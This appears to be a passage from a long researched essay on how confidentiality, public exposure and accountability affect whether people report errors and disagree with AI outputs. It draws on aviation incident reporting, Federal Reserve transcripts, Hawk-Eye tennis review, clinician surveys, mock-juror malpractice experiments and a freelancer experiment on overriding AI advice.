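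Reports to ASRS increased after the immunity was cut, although aviation groups had warned that the cut would sharply reduce them. ASRS had received just over 17,000 reports in roughly its first three years. Reynard put the total at more than 297,000 after 19 years, so the average after the change was about 17,500 a year, roughly three times the earlier pace. By 1997 people were filing 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* put the total above 558,000 about five years later.

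This is a serious problem for the view that candor requires full immunity, but it doesn't prove that the narrower waiver made people more candid. Air traffic also grew, more people learned about the system, and the new rule gave everyone involved in an incident a reason to file separately. If two airliners came too close, one report could previously protect both crews and the controller, but now each of them needed their own. Eisenbraun expected this and warned that it could keep the number of reports up while changing what they were like.

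The reports contain many admissions. Reynard writes that reporters describe human errors in more than 70% of them and that most are frank about their own errors. But Bond wrote in 1979 that observers or third parties filed six out of 10 reports involving human error, which would make many of them accusations.

A pilot's report to NASA exists only because the pilot chose to write it, but when an overseer rejects an AI output, the software usually records the rejection automatically. A confidential channel like ASRS can't make the rejection itself more honest. It would be more useful for collecting the overseer's reasons, or for hearing from a radiologist who realizes a day later that they approved a bad result.

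In that second situation, the waiver is valuable only to someone who might otherwise get caught. A pilot who believes a controller saw the mistake has a strong reason to file a report, while one who is sure nobody noticed gains no legal protection by filing. Similarly, if a hospital never traces the AI errors that its radiologists approve, promising not to punish those who report them will give radiologists very little reason to do so. Better detection and immunity for people who report could therefore work together, provided that people have to report before an investigation begins.

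### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Pilots gained a friendlier reader in 1976. In 1993 members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, learned that verbatim transcripts of their meetings existed and that the public, a potentially less friendly reader, was going to see them. According to Woolley and Gardner, in *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation*, the committee released transcripts after a delay from 1994 and agreed to release those of earlier, secret meetings going back to the 1970s.

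This case is unusually valuable because the older transcripts record what members said when they did not expect publication. Researchers can therefore compare the same committee's private and public conversations. Nobody has a comparable record of a Florida hospital's meetings about patient deaths.

Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had told Congress that in meetings members tested new ideas, rejected many of them and changed their minds. If strangers will later read what they said, people may be less willing to propose ideas that will probably be rejected.

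Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this worry. They modeled members who care about their careers and compared their incentives to dissent in public and in private. They then examined the committee's deliberations and found that members became less inclined to voice disagreement with the chairman once they expected publication. What members said matters because someone can argue against a proposal and still vote for it.

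A simple before-and-after comparison has an obvious weakness. The economy changed in the 1990s, and so did Greenspan's reputation, so members might have disagreed less anyway. Hansen, McMahon and Prat, writing in 2018, addressed this by using the logic of career concerns. A newcomer has more reputation to gain or lose from each remark than a veteran whose ability is already well known. If publication matters, newcomers should change more than veterans, while a change in the economy should affect both. (Andrea Prat is the economist whose model separated seeing an expert's action from seeing its consequences.)

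They analyzed the language of the transcripts by computer and found evidence of two opposing effects. Members conformed more, which is the harm that Meade and Stasavage had looked for, but they also became more disciplined and prepared better. A measure of members' influence suggested that the benefit of discipline outweighed the harm of conformity. Influence is a reasonable measure of whether members were adding to the discussion, but influential members can still be wrong, so the result doesn't establish that the committee chose better interest rates.

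The formal votes changed in a less expected way. Calomiris (2020) reports that regional Federal Reserve bank presidents dissented 241 times between 1957 and 2013, and that governors, who sit on the Federal Reserve's board in Washington, dissented 208 times. But from 1994 to 2013, presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents. These totals imply the following averages:

| Dissents per year | 1957–1993 | 1994–2013 |
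|---|---|---|
| Bank presidents | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Governors | 5.5 | 0.2 |

Publication applied equally to both groups, so it can't easily explain why only one of them almost stopped dissenting. The committee had also published its votes long before 1993. Calomiris's explanation is that members negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors work in the same place as the chairman, which presumably makes that easier for them.

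Some of the dissent missing from the transcripts may have moved to private conversations beforehand. The committee could then still benefit from an objection that never appears in the record. Similarly, a radiologist who fears the override log might quietly ask a colleague for a second opinion. The patient would be no worse off, but anyone using the log to learn how often the AI goes wrong would be misled.

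Among the settings relevant to AI oversight, the committee most resembles a hospital peer review meeting that loses its privilege. Colleagues could already hear who said what, and the change let outsiders find out too, without adding any new punishment. The committee is a weaker model for a radiologist alone with a screen, who has nobody in the room to impress and no chairman to contradict. The mixed result still complicates both of the main hypotheses about confidentiality, because the same exposure appears to have made people prepare better and disagree less.

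### Umpires under Hawk-Eye

Researchers can't check pilots' reports or central bankers' transcripts against known right answers. They can count the near misses that pilots reported but not the ones pilots kept quiet about, and nobody can say with certainty what the right interest rate was in 1994. A tennis umpire's line call does have a right answer, because the ball landed either in or out.

From March 2006, players at some professional tennis tournaments could challenge an official's call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructed where the ball had landed, and the stadium's big screen showed everyone the result. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when they were wrong. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affected officials' original calls.

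Hawk-Eye had been recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge anything. The researchers could therefore identify mistakes under both sets of rules, including mistakes that nobody challenged. They compared 109 men's singles matches without review to 589 with it. For balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, the unadjusted figures are:

| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Without review | With review, before correction | With review, after correction |
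|---|---|---|---|
| Called "in" but landed out | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Called "out" but landed in | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

The system corrected many mistakes, but it is less clear whether it made the officials themselves more accurate. After adjusting for the distance and speed of the ball and other differences between matches, Almog and colleagues estimate that the officials' own error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. Still, there is no sign that officials relaxed overall because a machine would catch their mistakes, the effect that the negligence hypothesis might predict.

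Officials became more likely to call close balls in, which changed the kind of mistake they made. When balls landed up to 20 mm out, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. When balls landed up to 20 mm in, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Almog and colleagues attribute this mainly to what happens after a successful challenge. If an official calls a ball "in" during a rally and the screen shows it was out, the point is settled. If the official wrongly calls a ball "out", the call has already stopped play, and the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, a decision the players can also dispute. Officials can avoid this more unpleasant kind of mistake by calling doubtful balls "in".

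Officials' calls within matches fit this explanation. After the screen overturned a call, officials shifted later close calls away from the mistake it had exposed. The shift was about nine points larger for each overturned "out" call than for each overturned "in" call.

Less cynically, officials may have learned from the big screen that they had been calling too many close balls out. Without review, they ruled only 43% of balls within 20 mm of the line to be in, compared with 49% with review. If such balls land about equally often on either side, 43% was too low. The two kinds of mistake also became almost equally common overall, which supports this explanation. But learning can't fully explain the change, because the error rate for serves within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 points. Almog and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate learning from embarrassment or from the wish to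 avoid an argument.

The size of the shift is also uncertain. Tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and the data include only seven tournaments without review. When the researchers compared only events they had observed under both rules, the contrast between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and could have been due to chance. Its direction stayed the same whichever event they left out.

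Hawk-Eye mainly changed how likely an umpire's mistake was to be exposed, and how publicly. The tennis authorities didn't use its data to grade officials for the first couple of years, and a senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Umpires changed their calls without any formal threat. If the same holds for AI oversight, a hospital that promises not to discipline radiologists for overriding the AI may still change their decisions by displaying their mistakes.

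An umpire makes a call before the machine checks it, whereas a radiologist sees the AI's finding before deciding. The umpire's situation is closer to a later audit of the radiologist's decisions. Suppose a hospital starts using patients' eventual diagnoses to check every AI-flagged clot that radiologists reject, but never checks the ones they accept. Radiologists would then face an awkward meeting over a wrong rejection but no consequences for a wrong acceptance. They could respond as the umpires did, by accepting more doubtful findings. The audit would find fewer wrong rejections and the override rate would fall, but more patients would take blood thinners for clots they didn't have.

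Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. In the tennis data, the change in officials' behavior added to the value of the review system when the two kinds mattered about equally, but reduced it once a mistaken "in" call mattered more than roughly four times as much as a mistaken "out" call, even though fewer mistakes remained in total.

Hawk-Eye is also unusually hard to dispute, because its average error is 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the width of a tennis ball. Almog and colleagues expect people to react differently to a less reliable system, because people can reasonably blame the machine when it disagrees with them. Most hospitals have nothing as accurate for checking a scan.

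Baseball began a similar experiment in 2026, when Major League Baseball introduced a system that lets players challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls. Almog and colleagues cite two early studies of the system. One found that umpires shift their calls within a game when the pressure from challenges comes mostly from one side. The other found that umpires adjust their close calls after the system overturns one of their calls, but only briefly.

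## What clinicians, AI overseers and data annotators say in surveys and interviews

Records of tennis officials' calls show that their behavior changed, but not why. Researchers have spent decades asking health workers why they don't report errors, and have more recently begun to interview people who check AI. The older research is only a rough guide to AI oversight, because someone who files a hospital incident report is often admitting a mistake or accusing a colleague, while someone who objects to an AI's finding may be doing neither.

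### Why clinicians don't report

Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, reviewed 110 articles with more than 29,000 participants. They counted 748 mentions of things that discourage reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the largest category, with 161 mentions, and problems with the reporting process came second, with 110. These were the most common barriers in the two categories, with the kind of change that might remove each:

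| Barrier | Mentions | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| General fear of consequences | 51 | Depends on the fear |
| Fear of litigation | 30 | Privilege |
| Time needed to report | 29 | A shorter form |
| Complicated process | 28 | A simpler form |
| Fear of blame | 24 | Immunity, or a different manager |
| Fear of being judged | 22 | Anonymity |
| Lack of anonymity or confidentiality | 22 | Anonymity or confidentiality |

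Slow and complicated forms drew 57 mentions, nearly twice as many as lawsuits, and keeping reports secret would not shorten the forms. But the tally measures how often articles mentioned a barrier, not how many people it stopped. An article that mentioned the same fear twice counted twice, and the review gave a study of eight people the same weight as one of 2,185. Most of the articles relied on questionnaires, so the counts also depend on which fears the researchers listed.

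Bany Hamdan, Javison and Alharbi (2023), in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, surveyed staff at a cancer center in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in 2019, and 211 of 250 (84%) replied. Of those who replied, 59% worried about legal action and 49% about disciplinary action. Only 29% doubted that the hospital would keep their information confidential. A third said the reporting form took too long, and a third said they never got any feedback.

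So at least 64 people worried about legal action without saying that they doubted the hospital's confidentiality. They may have thought that a court could override the hospital's promise, or that a patient could sue whether or not anyone filed a report. The promise wouldn't reassure them in either case.

Bany Hamdan and colleagues also asked which of 11 changes would improve reporting. Of the 139 nurses, 114 endorsed the top choice, clear guidelines, and 105 endorsed legal protection. Legal protection ranked eighth, even though 64% of the nurses feared legal action. Most people endorsed nearly all the changes, so the ranking is weak evidence of what they need most.

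Some clinicians are more afraid of the people they work for. For *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, Anderson, Stephens and colleagues (2024) surveyed 116 surgeons and urologists at the University of Kentucky, of whom 39 (34%) replied. Two-thirds felt incident reports were used to write up the person instead of the problem, and about as many said they heard too little about what changed afterwards. Sixteen of the 24 senior physicians thought people in authority were open to safety concerns, but only three of the 15 residents (doctors still in training) agreed.

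With so few replies, these percentages could easily be inaccurate. Still, the gap between senior and junior doctors is large, and a department head relying on personal impressions would probably miss it. Confidentiality won't help a resident much if the senior physician is one of the few people allowed to read the report.

### The division that feared lawsuits more and reported better

Fear of lawsuits may not be the main obstacle to reporting. Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2016), in *Incident reporting systems*, found that, if anything, staff reported more where that fear was greater. They interviewed 40 people in general internal medicine and 45 in obstetrics and neonatology (the care of newborns) at a teaching hospital in Ontario, Canada, where both divisions used the same electronic reporting system.

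The threat of litigation was stronger in obstetrics and neonatology. One interviewee said a claim over a newborn's care could come up to two years after the child reached adulthood, whereas adult patients had three years to file one. Yet obstetrics staff routinely reported near misses, while internal medicine staff rarely did.

Obstetrics had a list of events that staff had to report, such as a newborn's blood pH below 7, even if the baby was fine. A physician said the list helped when colleagues asked why anyone was reporting a healthy baby. A team from several professions reviewed the reports, and staff could see results. After several people reported a faulty call bell, someone fixed it. Reports also showed that babies' breathing tubes were accidentally coming out more often than any one nurse could have noticed, and the unit started a project to prevent it. In internal medicine, a nurse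 said that reports vanished once sent. A physician there had reported a distressing event, heard nothing back, and lost the motivation to report again.

Hewitt and colleagues relied on what people told them and didn't compare reporting rates. Obstetrics had also run its own reporting system for years before the hospital introduced a common one, so its staff had more practice. Fear of lawsuits may even have encouraged some reporting. The interviewee who described the long wait for claims worried about facing a lawsuit with no record of the event.

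A radiology department could copy the list of compulsory reports by requiring a short report whenever the final diagnosis contradicted the AI. A radiologist who filed one would then be following a rule, so colleagues would have less reason to infer anything from it.

How a hospital responds to an incident may also affect how much the threat of a lawsuit matters. Renkema, Broekhuis and Ahaus (2014), in *Conditions that influence the impact of malpractice litigation risk on physicians’ behavior*, interviewed 22 people in the Netherlands, only five of them as physicians. A patient safety official described a hospital that stands by physicians who report a calamity themselves, show regret and cooperate, unless they were reckless. This resembles the waiver that US pilots get for reporting promptly. Renkema and colleagues suggest that such support makes physicians more willing to report, but they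 didn't measure this.

### Surgeons who say anonymous reports are a weapon

People named in anonymous reports see anonymity differently from those who file them. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* (Moore, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 152 surgeons about anonymous reports and about focused professional practice evaluation, a formal review of an individual doctor's performance. Of the 112 who answered a question about the system's problems, 76 (68%) cited misuse. Only 6% rated the system effective, and 57% said they now avoided complex or high-risk cases.

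One surgeon had received an anonymous complaint for taking too many X-ray images during an operation, and another for taking too few with a different patient. A surgeon who had served on committees that review such reports said they are rarely anonymous in practice, because the writer's perspective often reveals their role. If that is typical, the reports fail to protect their writers, and the people they accuse still have no one to respond to.

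The survey can't establish how common any of this is. Moore and colleagues emailed it to the surgeons in one investigator's personal archive, posted it on LinkedIn, on a radiology website and in a WhatsApp group for spine surgeons, and let people forward it. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so there is no response rate. About four in five respondents had received a report themselves, and surgeons with a grievance had the most reason to reply. The survey also combined anonymous reports with formal reviews, so it is hard to tell which caused the harm, and it left out the nurses and other staff who file reports.

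The mechanism the surgeons describe is still plausible, because an anonymous author faces no consequences for a false accusation. Objections to AI are less open to this abuse, because software has no career to ruin and someone else can usually check the objection against the original scan. But if a colleague has already approved the AI's finding, an objection to it is also a complaint about the colleague, so the surgeons' worries apply.

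### People who oversee AI

Interviews with people who oversee AI have mostly been about whether they can do the job at all. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 people in total who had experience grading students' work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Faas and colleagues say there was no direct time pressure, because they had asked participants to try out approaches, not to finish. Most participants started regrading everything anyway and found they couldn't finish.

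Participants weren't sure whether they were supposed to grade or to oversee, or which decisions were theirs to make. Some felt useless or stressed. One insisted that somebody had to be responsible for the grades and that it couldn't be the AI.

Another participant looked for answers that the AI had marked too generously, and felt bad about taking points away from students. A member of the same group who looked for students the AI might have wrongly failed had a better time. This discomfort is a reason to withhold an objection regardless of who will read it. If many overseers felt the same way, their corrections would make the AI look too harsh even if it was too generous just as often.

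When participants designed their own software, two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer. One group thought a button to change grades would tempt them to start grading again. Leaving out the buttons may make the work more bearable, but it would leave no record of which answers anyone had looked at.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about supervising agents, AI systems that plan and write code with little help. The developers rarely watched the agents work. Many checked the results by skimming the code, trusting the agent's plan, or relying on automated tests. One said that critiquing every step isn't practical for someone who has to move fast. Several felt they had little control over how the agents worked, and one said that another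 team had probably chosen the underlying model.

One developer used an AI agent's code to release a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month. The developer said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit", but also admitted to not knowing the language well enough to judge. Confidentiality can't help in such cases, because the reviewer doesn't know enough to object.

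Another developer did read and approve every line of important code, because colleagues in meetings would rely on the developer's understanding of it to make decisions. Expecting to answer for the code made this developer check it more carefully. This is one anecdote, but it fits the small model of checking and speaking.

Neither team prepared questions about surveillance or about how employers measure oversight work, so the lack of complaints on those subjects means very little. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, partly because non-disclosure agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. Employees might hesitate to complain about monitoring to a researcher from their own company.

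### Raters under the clock and under the majority

People paid to rate AI outputs describe being measured. For a Guardian article, Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate Google's AI products. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom the article quotes, reprinted it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Another said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

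When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus. One worker said that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". If only the final ratings are kept, the developer sees that the two raters agree and can't tell that they first disagreed. This is one worker's account, though Casilli also thought that social dynamics could skew such decisions. Google replied that ratings are one of many pieces of data it uses to measure its systems and don't directly affect its models. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

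Some raters also believe they can lose their jobs for speaking up. Levario, who led a team of raters, alleged that GlobalLogic deleted internal posts about working conditions after he circulated a union survey (Fortune, 2025). According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, the company reportedly fired more than 200 workers, and two raters filed complaints with the US labor board. These disputes are about pay and conditions, so they don't establish that anyone was punished for disagreeing with an AI, but they might still make raters who watched them reluctant to stand out.

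Some research projects have rules that pressure annotators to agree. In *CMHG* (2025), which covers headlines in minority languages of China, annotators scored how well a headline matched its article. An annotator earned 0.25 yuan for scoring on the same side as the majority and another 0.25 for also scoring within 1.5 points of the average. The project discarded any score more than two points from the majority's. An annotator who alone noticed a misleading headline could therefore lose the reward and have the score deleted. Theory predicts that people paid this way will hide honest minority views, and the discard rule would remove those views from the data even if annotators reported them.

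Other projects have looked for careless work without treating disagreement as proof of it. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) calculated each annotator's rate of agreement and time per story after every batch, examined unusual cases by hand, and replaced about 360 responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) required annotators to explain 28% of their choices in writing and removed those who repeatedly gave poor or copied explanations. Annotators could pass that check with an unpopular opinion if they gave a sensible reason for it, but probably not by clicking at random. These papers describe the rules but not how annotators responded to them.

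### What asking people can't settle

Questionnaires about reporting usually cover only what people decide to do after they notice an error. The Riyadh survey listed 15 possible hindrances, and failing to notice the error wasn't among them. Such a survey can identify people like Team A, who see errors and keep quiet, but not people like Team B, who don't look. Respondents may also prefer a respectable answer, since fear of a lawsuit is easier to admit than carelessness. In the Riyadh survey, 84% of staff rejected the suggestion that they would put their own interests first by hiding or denying an error. The developers spoke openly about skimming, perhaps because they saw it as efficient.

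The surveys show that many clinicians fear consequences in court and at work. But the example of the obstetrics staff suggests that a fear can be widespread without being what stops people from reporting. Removing some other obstacle may be enough to increase reporting. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ngo and others in which physicians who filed a report got a response from another physician within a week, and the share of reports that came from physicians doubled. Testing whether confidentiality would increase objections to AI as much would require changing who can read the objections and then counting those that overseers file.

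## Experiments on being watched and being blamed for disagreeing

Experiments can directly test how people judge disagreement with an AI and how being watched affects it. In some, members of the public judge doctors who disagreed with an AI. In others, an evaluator can see how often some workers follow an AI's advice but not how often others do. Mock jurors blame doctors for disagreeing with an AI that was right, which could discourage disagreement, but workers who know that an employer is watching disagree with the AI more.

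### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

A radiologist reads a stroke patient's CT scan and reports no bleeding in the brain. In fact there is bleeding, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage and sues. Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues put this case to 652 people acting as jurors. Another 682 people read about a radiologist who missed a cancer. The mistake was always the same within each case, but the researchers varied what jurors heard about an AI. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, gives these approximate results for the brain bleed:

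| What jurors heard about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and a known share of its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In a fifth condition, the AI had found the bleed and jurors also learned how often it raises false alarms. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people who knew the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise see AI as something like magic.

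With about 130 people in each group, the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the jump to nearly 75% is harder to explain that way.

Once the AI has flagged a bleed, the 56% liability rate for cases without AI no longer applies, and the radiologist can avoid the higher rate only by agreeing with the AI. Suppose a radiologist rejects 100 such alarms and is right about 95 of them. If all five patients with a missed bleed sue and juries behave like these volunteers, the radiologist would lose between three and four cases on average, about one more than without AI. A radiologist who accepted all 100 alarms would lose no cases over a missed bleed. But 95 patients who weren't bleeding would be treated as if they were, and some of them might go without t-PA, a drug that dissolves the clot causing a stroke but can make a bleed much worse.

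That is a reason not to leave a record of disagreement, and it discourages good objections as well as bad ones, because the radiologist doesn't know in advance which five are wrong. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients face extra tests and worry when radiologists avoid disagreeing.

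Keeping only the radiologist's rejection out of court would do little to remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Parikh and Lexa note that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images. A lawyer who had the AI's finding and the radiologist's report could see that they disagreed. To remove the penalty, a court would have to exclude the AI's finding too, even though it is evidence about how the hospital treated the patient.

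Disclosing more seems to help the defense in these experiments. Jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong, and hospitals need records of its errors to calculate that rate. If every radiologist avoids recording disagreement, the defense loses some of its best evidence.

### Reading the scan twice

The same research group tested whether radiologists could protect themselves by changing how they work. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes how 282 people each read one of two versions of the brain bleed case. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked at the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterward. The radiologist wrongly reported no bleed every time.

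Of the 142 people who read about a single reading, 106 (75%) sided with the patient. Of the 140 who read about two readings, 74 (53%) did, close to the share among jurors in the earlier experiment who heard nothing about an AI.

The radiologist who read the scan twice disagreed with the AI just as openly and left a fuller record, including an opinion formed before the AI could influence it. Jurors may have taken this as a sign of care, though the researchers didn't test why it helped. Reading twice also takes longer, and Bernstein leaves each practice to decide whether the legal protection is worth the time.

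The participants read a short case description online, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. They may react more strongly to one vivid detail about an AI than a real jury would after days of testimony. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial, but radiologists can still fear a jury, and settlements depend partly on what lawyers expect a jury to do.

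### When the AI recommends something unusual

The radiology cases can't separate blame for contradicting an AI from blame for missing what it found. An experiment about cancer treatment is better suited to separating them. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people in the United States and Germany to judge a doctor who chose a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient.

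Participants rated how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision, from 1 to 7. The average ratings look clearest when arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Who judged | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US public | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
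| German doctors | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The US public penalized the doctor 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for going against the AI, whichever dose the patient got. The penalty was modest, but it applied even to a doctor who had rejected unusual advice and given the standard treatment. Among German doctors, the penalty was clear only for the nonstandard dose, and among the German public only for the standard one.

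Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize instead that when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, people judged accepting and rejecting that advice about equally reasonable. Rejecting it meant going against the AI but also giving the usual treatment, so the two considerations roughly canceled out. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had found the same pattern in a sample of 2,000 US adults, so growing familiarity with AI doesn't seem to have changed it much.

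The German doctors matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. One might expect experts to be less impressed by an AI than jurors are, but the doctors were, if anything, more influenced by its advice. There were only 248 of them, all from academic hospitals, and they judged a single case. (The penalty may not extend to other professions. In survey experiments about judges who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice, Americans did not shift blame in this way.)

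In all of these cases, the patient had come to harm. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm never appears before a jury, so the experiments do not test how people would judge that decision. They also leave out patients harmed because a doctor accepted an AI's mistaken alarm. The experiments measure blame for disagreements that turned out badly. A hospital that reviewed successful rejections along with failed ones might judge the same radiologist quite differently.

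### Workers who disagree because someone is watching

An employer sees many decisions, including those where the AI was wrong. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how this kind of observation affects people by hiring 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labor market. All of them had done data labeling or similar work on the platform before. (Almog also worked on the study of tennis umpires.)

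Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and truck. They chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and, if it differed, decided whether to switch. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Afterwards a human resources specialist would score them, and 30% would get another job at double the pay.

The specialist would see how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to pick whoever was likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

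| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

When the AI disagreed with them, workers kept their own answer 36% of the time in private and 44% of the time when the specialist could see. The extra overrides were mostly mistakes. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points while switching fell by 4.3, a net loss of about 60 correct answers per 100 extra overrides.

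Being watched did not make the workers choose better moments to disagree. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate. Almog simulated workers in the private group rejecting a random selection of the AI recommendations they had accepted, until they switched to the AI's answer as rarely as the watched workers did. In the simulation, their gain from using the AI fell to almost exactly the watched workers' level.

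This is close to what Weitzner's model of reputation predicts. Workers objected more often when they were watched, and their objections were worse, so confidentiality would have reduced the number of objections and improved their quality. But Weitzner's model requires some workers to be better than the algorithm, and no worker in Almog's experiment was more accurate alone than the AI. When Almog let workers choose a compliment for their public profile, 12% of the private group chose praise for confidence in their own judgment, compared with 26% of workers who expected the profile to reveal whether they had used the AI more than average. The workers who expected this seem to have worried more about looking unsure of their own judgment than about looking unskilled.

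To reassure some workers, the experiment told them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they avoided the AI just as much. Several said that knowing their record had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by relying on the AI less.

The workers had some grounds for concern. Almog later showed returning workers their peers' accuracy and use of the AI, and paid them to predict which peers would do best at the task. They marked peers down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI than for one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking accurate partners. Almog also cites an experiment in which physicians thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

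In a companion experiment, Almog (2025) found that people ignored AI advice, and did worse, because of how they might look to others, even when others' opinions of them had no financial consequences.

The experiment undermines the idea that surveillance always suppresses disagreement, an assumption that is easy to make after reading about malpractice suits. It does not show that radiologists whose managers can see the log override too much. The freelancers had a short relationship with their employer, and labeling a blurred picture of a truck carries little risk and no threat of a lawsuit.

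### Paying for correct answers

Other recent experiments have made people care more about being right without adding an evaluator. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes one in which 450 participants solved puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave faulty advice. Half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the other half rejected 20%. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

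Paying for accuracy had a similar effect in one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Among its 853 participants, payment made answers more accurate only when people had AI advice, because it made them more willing to override the advice.

Both the paid participants and Almog's watched freelancers disagreed with an AI more often, but accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other. An employer who looked only at the override rate would have thought both groups had improved. The AIs were different, and a mostly accurate AI gives people fewer errors to correct. The incentives also differed, because a bonus for a correct answer gives people no reason to try to look independent.

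### What people have to answer for

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Some participants missed problems the aid hadn't pointed out, or followed its instructions when more reliable instruments contradicted it. People who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these mistakes.

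The finding was weaker among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots similar problems and found that telling them they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots already answer for their mistakes, so the experimenter's instructions may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

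In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of the wider research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will be held accountable, because those who find out afterwards tend to defend what they have already decided. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, because otherwise they can just agree with it. The audience should also care about how they reached the decision, not only how it turned out. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

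A malpractice trial does not meet most of these conditions. The jurors know that the patient came to harm and that the AI was right. They are supposed to judge whether the radiologist took reasonable care, but knowing the outcome seems to influence them, and radiologists can anticipate this. Reading a scan twice may help because it gives jurors evidence about the radiologist's process.

Almog's experiment satisfied more of the conditions. The workers knew from the start that they would be evaluated, and the evaluator had a stated interest in accuracy, but they still acted as though the evaluator preferred independence. So an employer may not be able to make its views unknown, or even neutral, by announcing that it cares only about accuracy. People will guess at what it really wants, and in this case the workers' peers did hold the prejudice the workers feared.

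### Secret votes and public votes

An overseer who works in a team may also have to disagree in front of colleagues. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, studied committees whose members want to appear competent, have information of varying quality, and talk before they vote. The researchers compared committees that revealed only the final decision with others that also revealed individual votes, or both the votes and the discussion.

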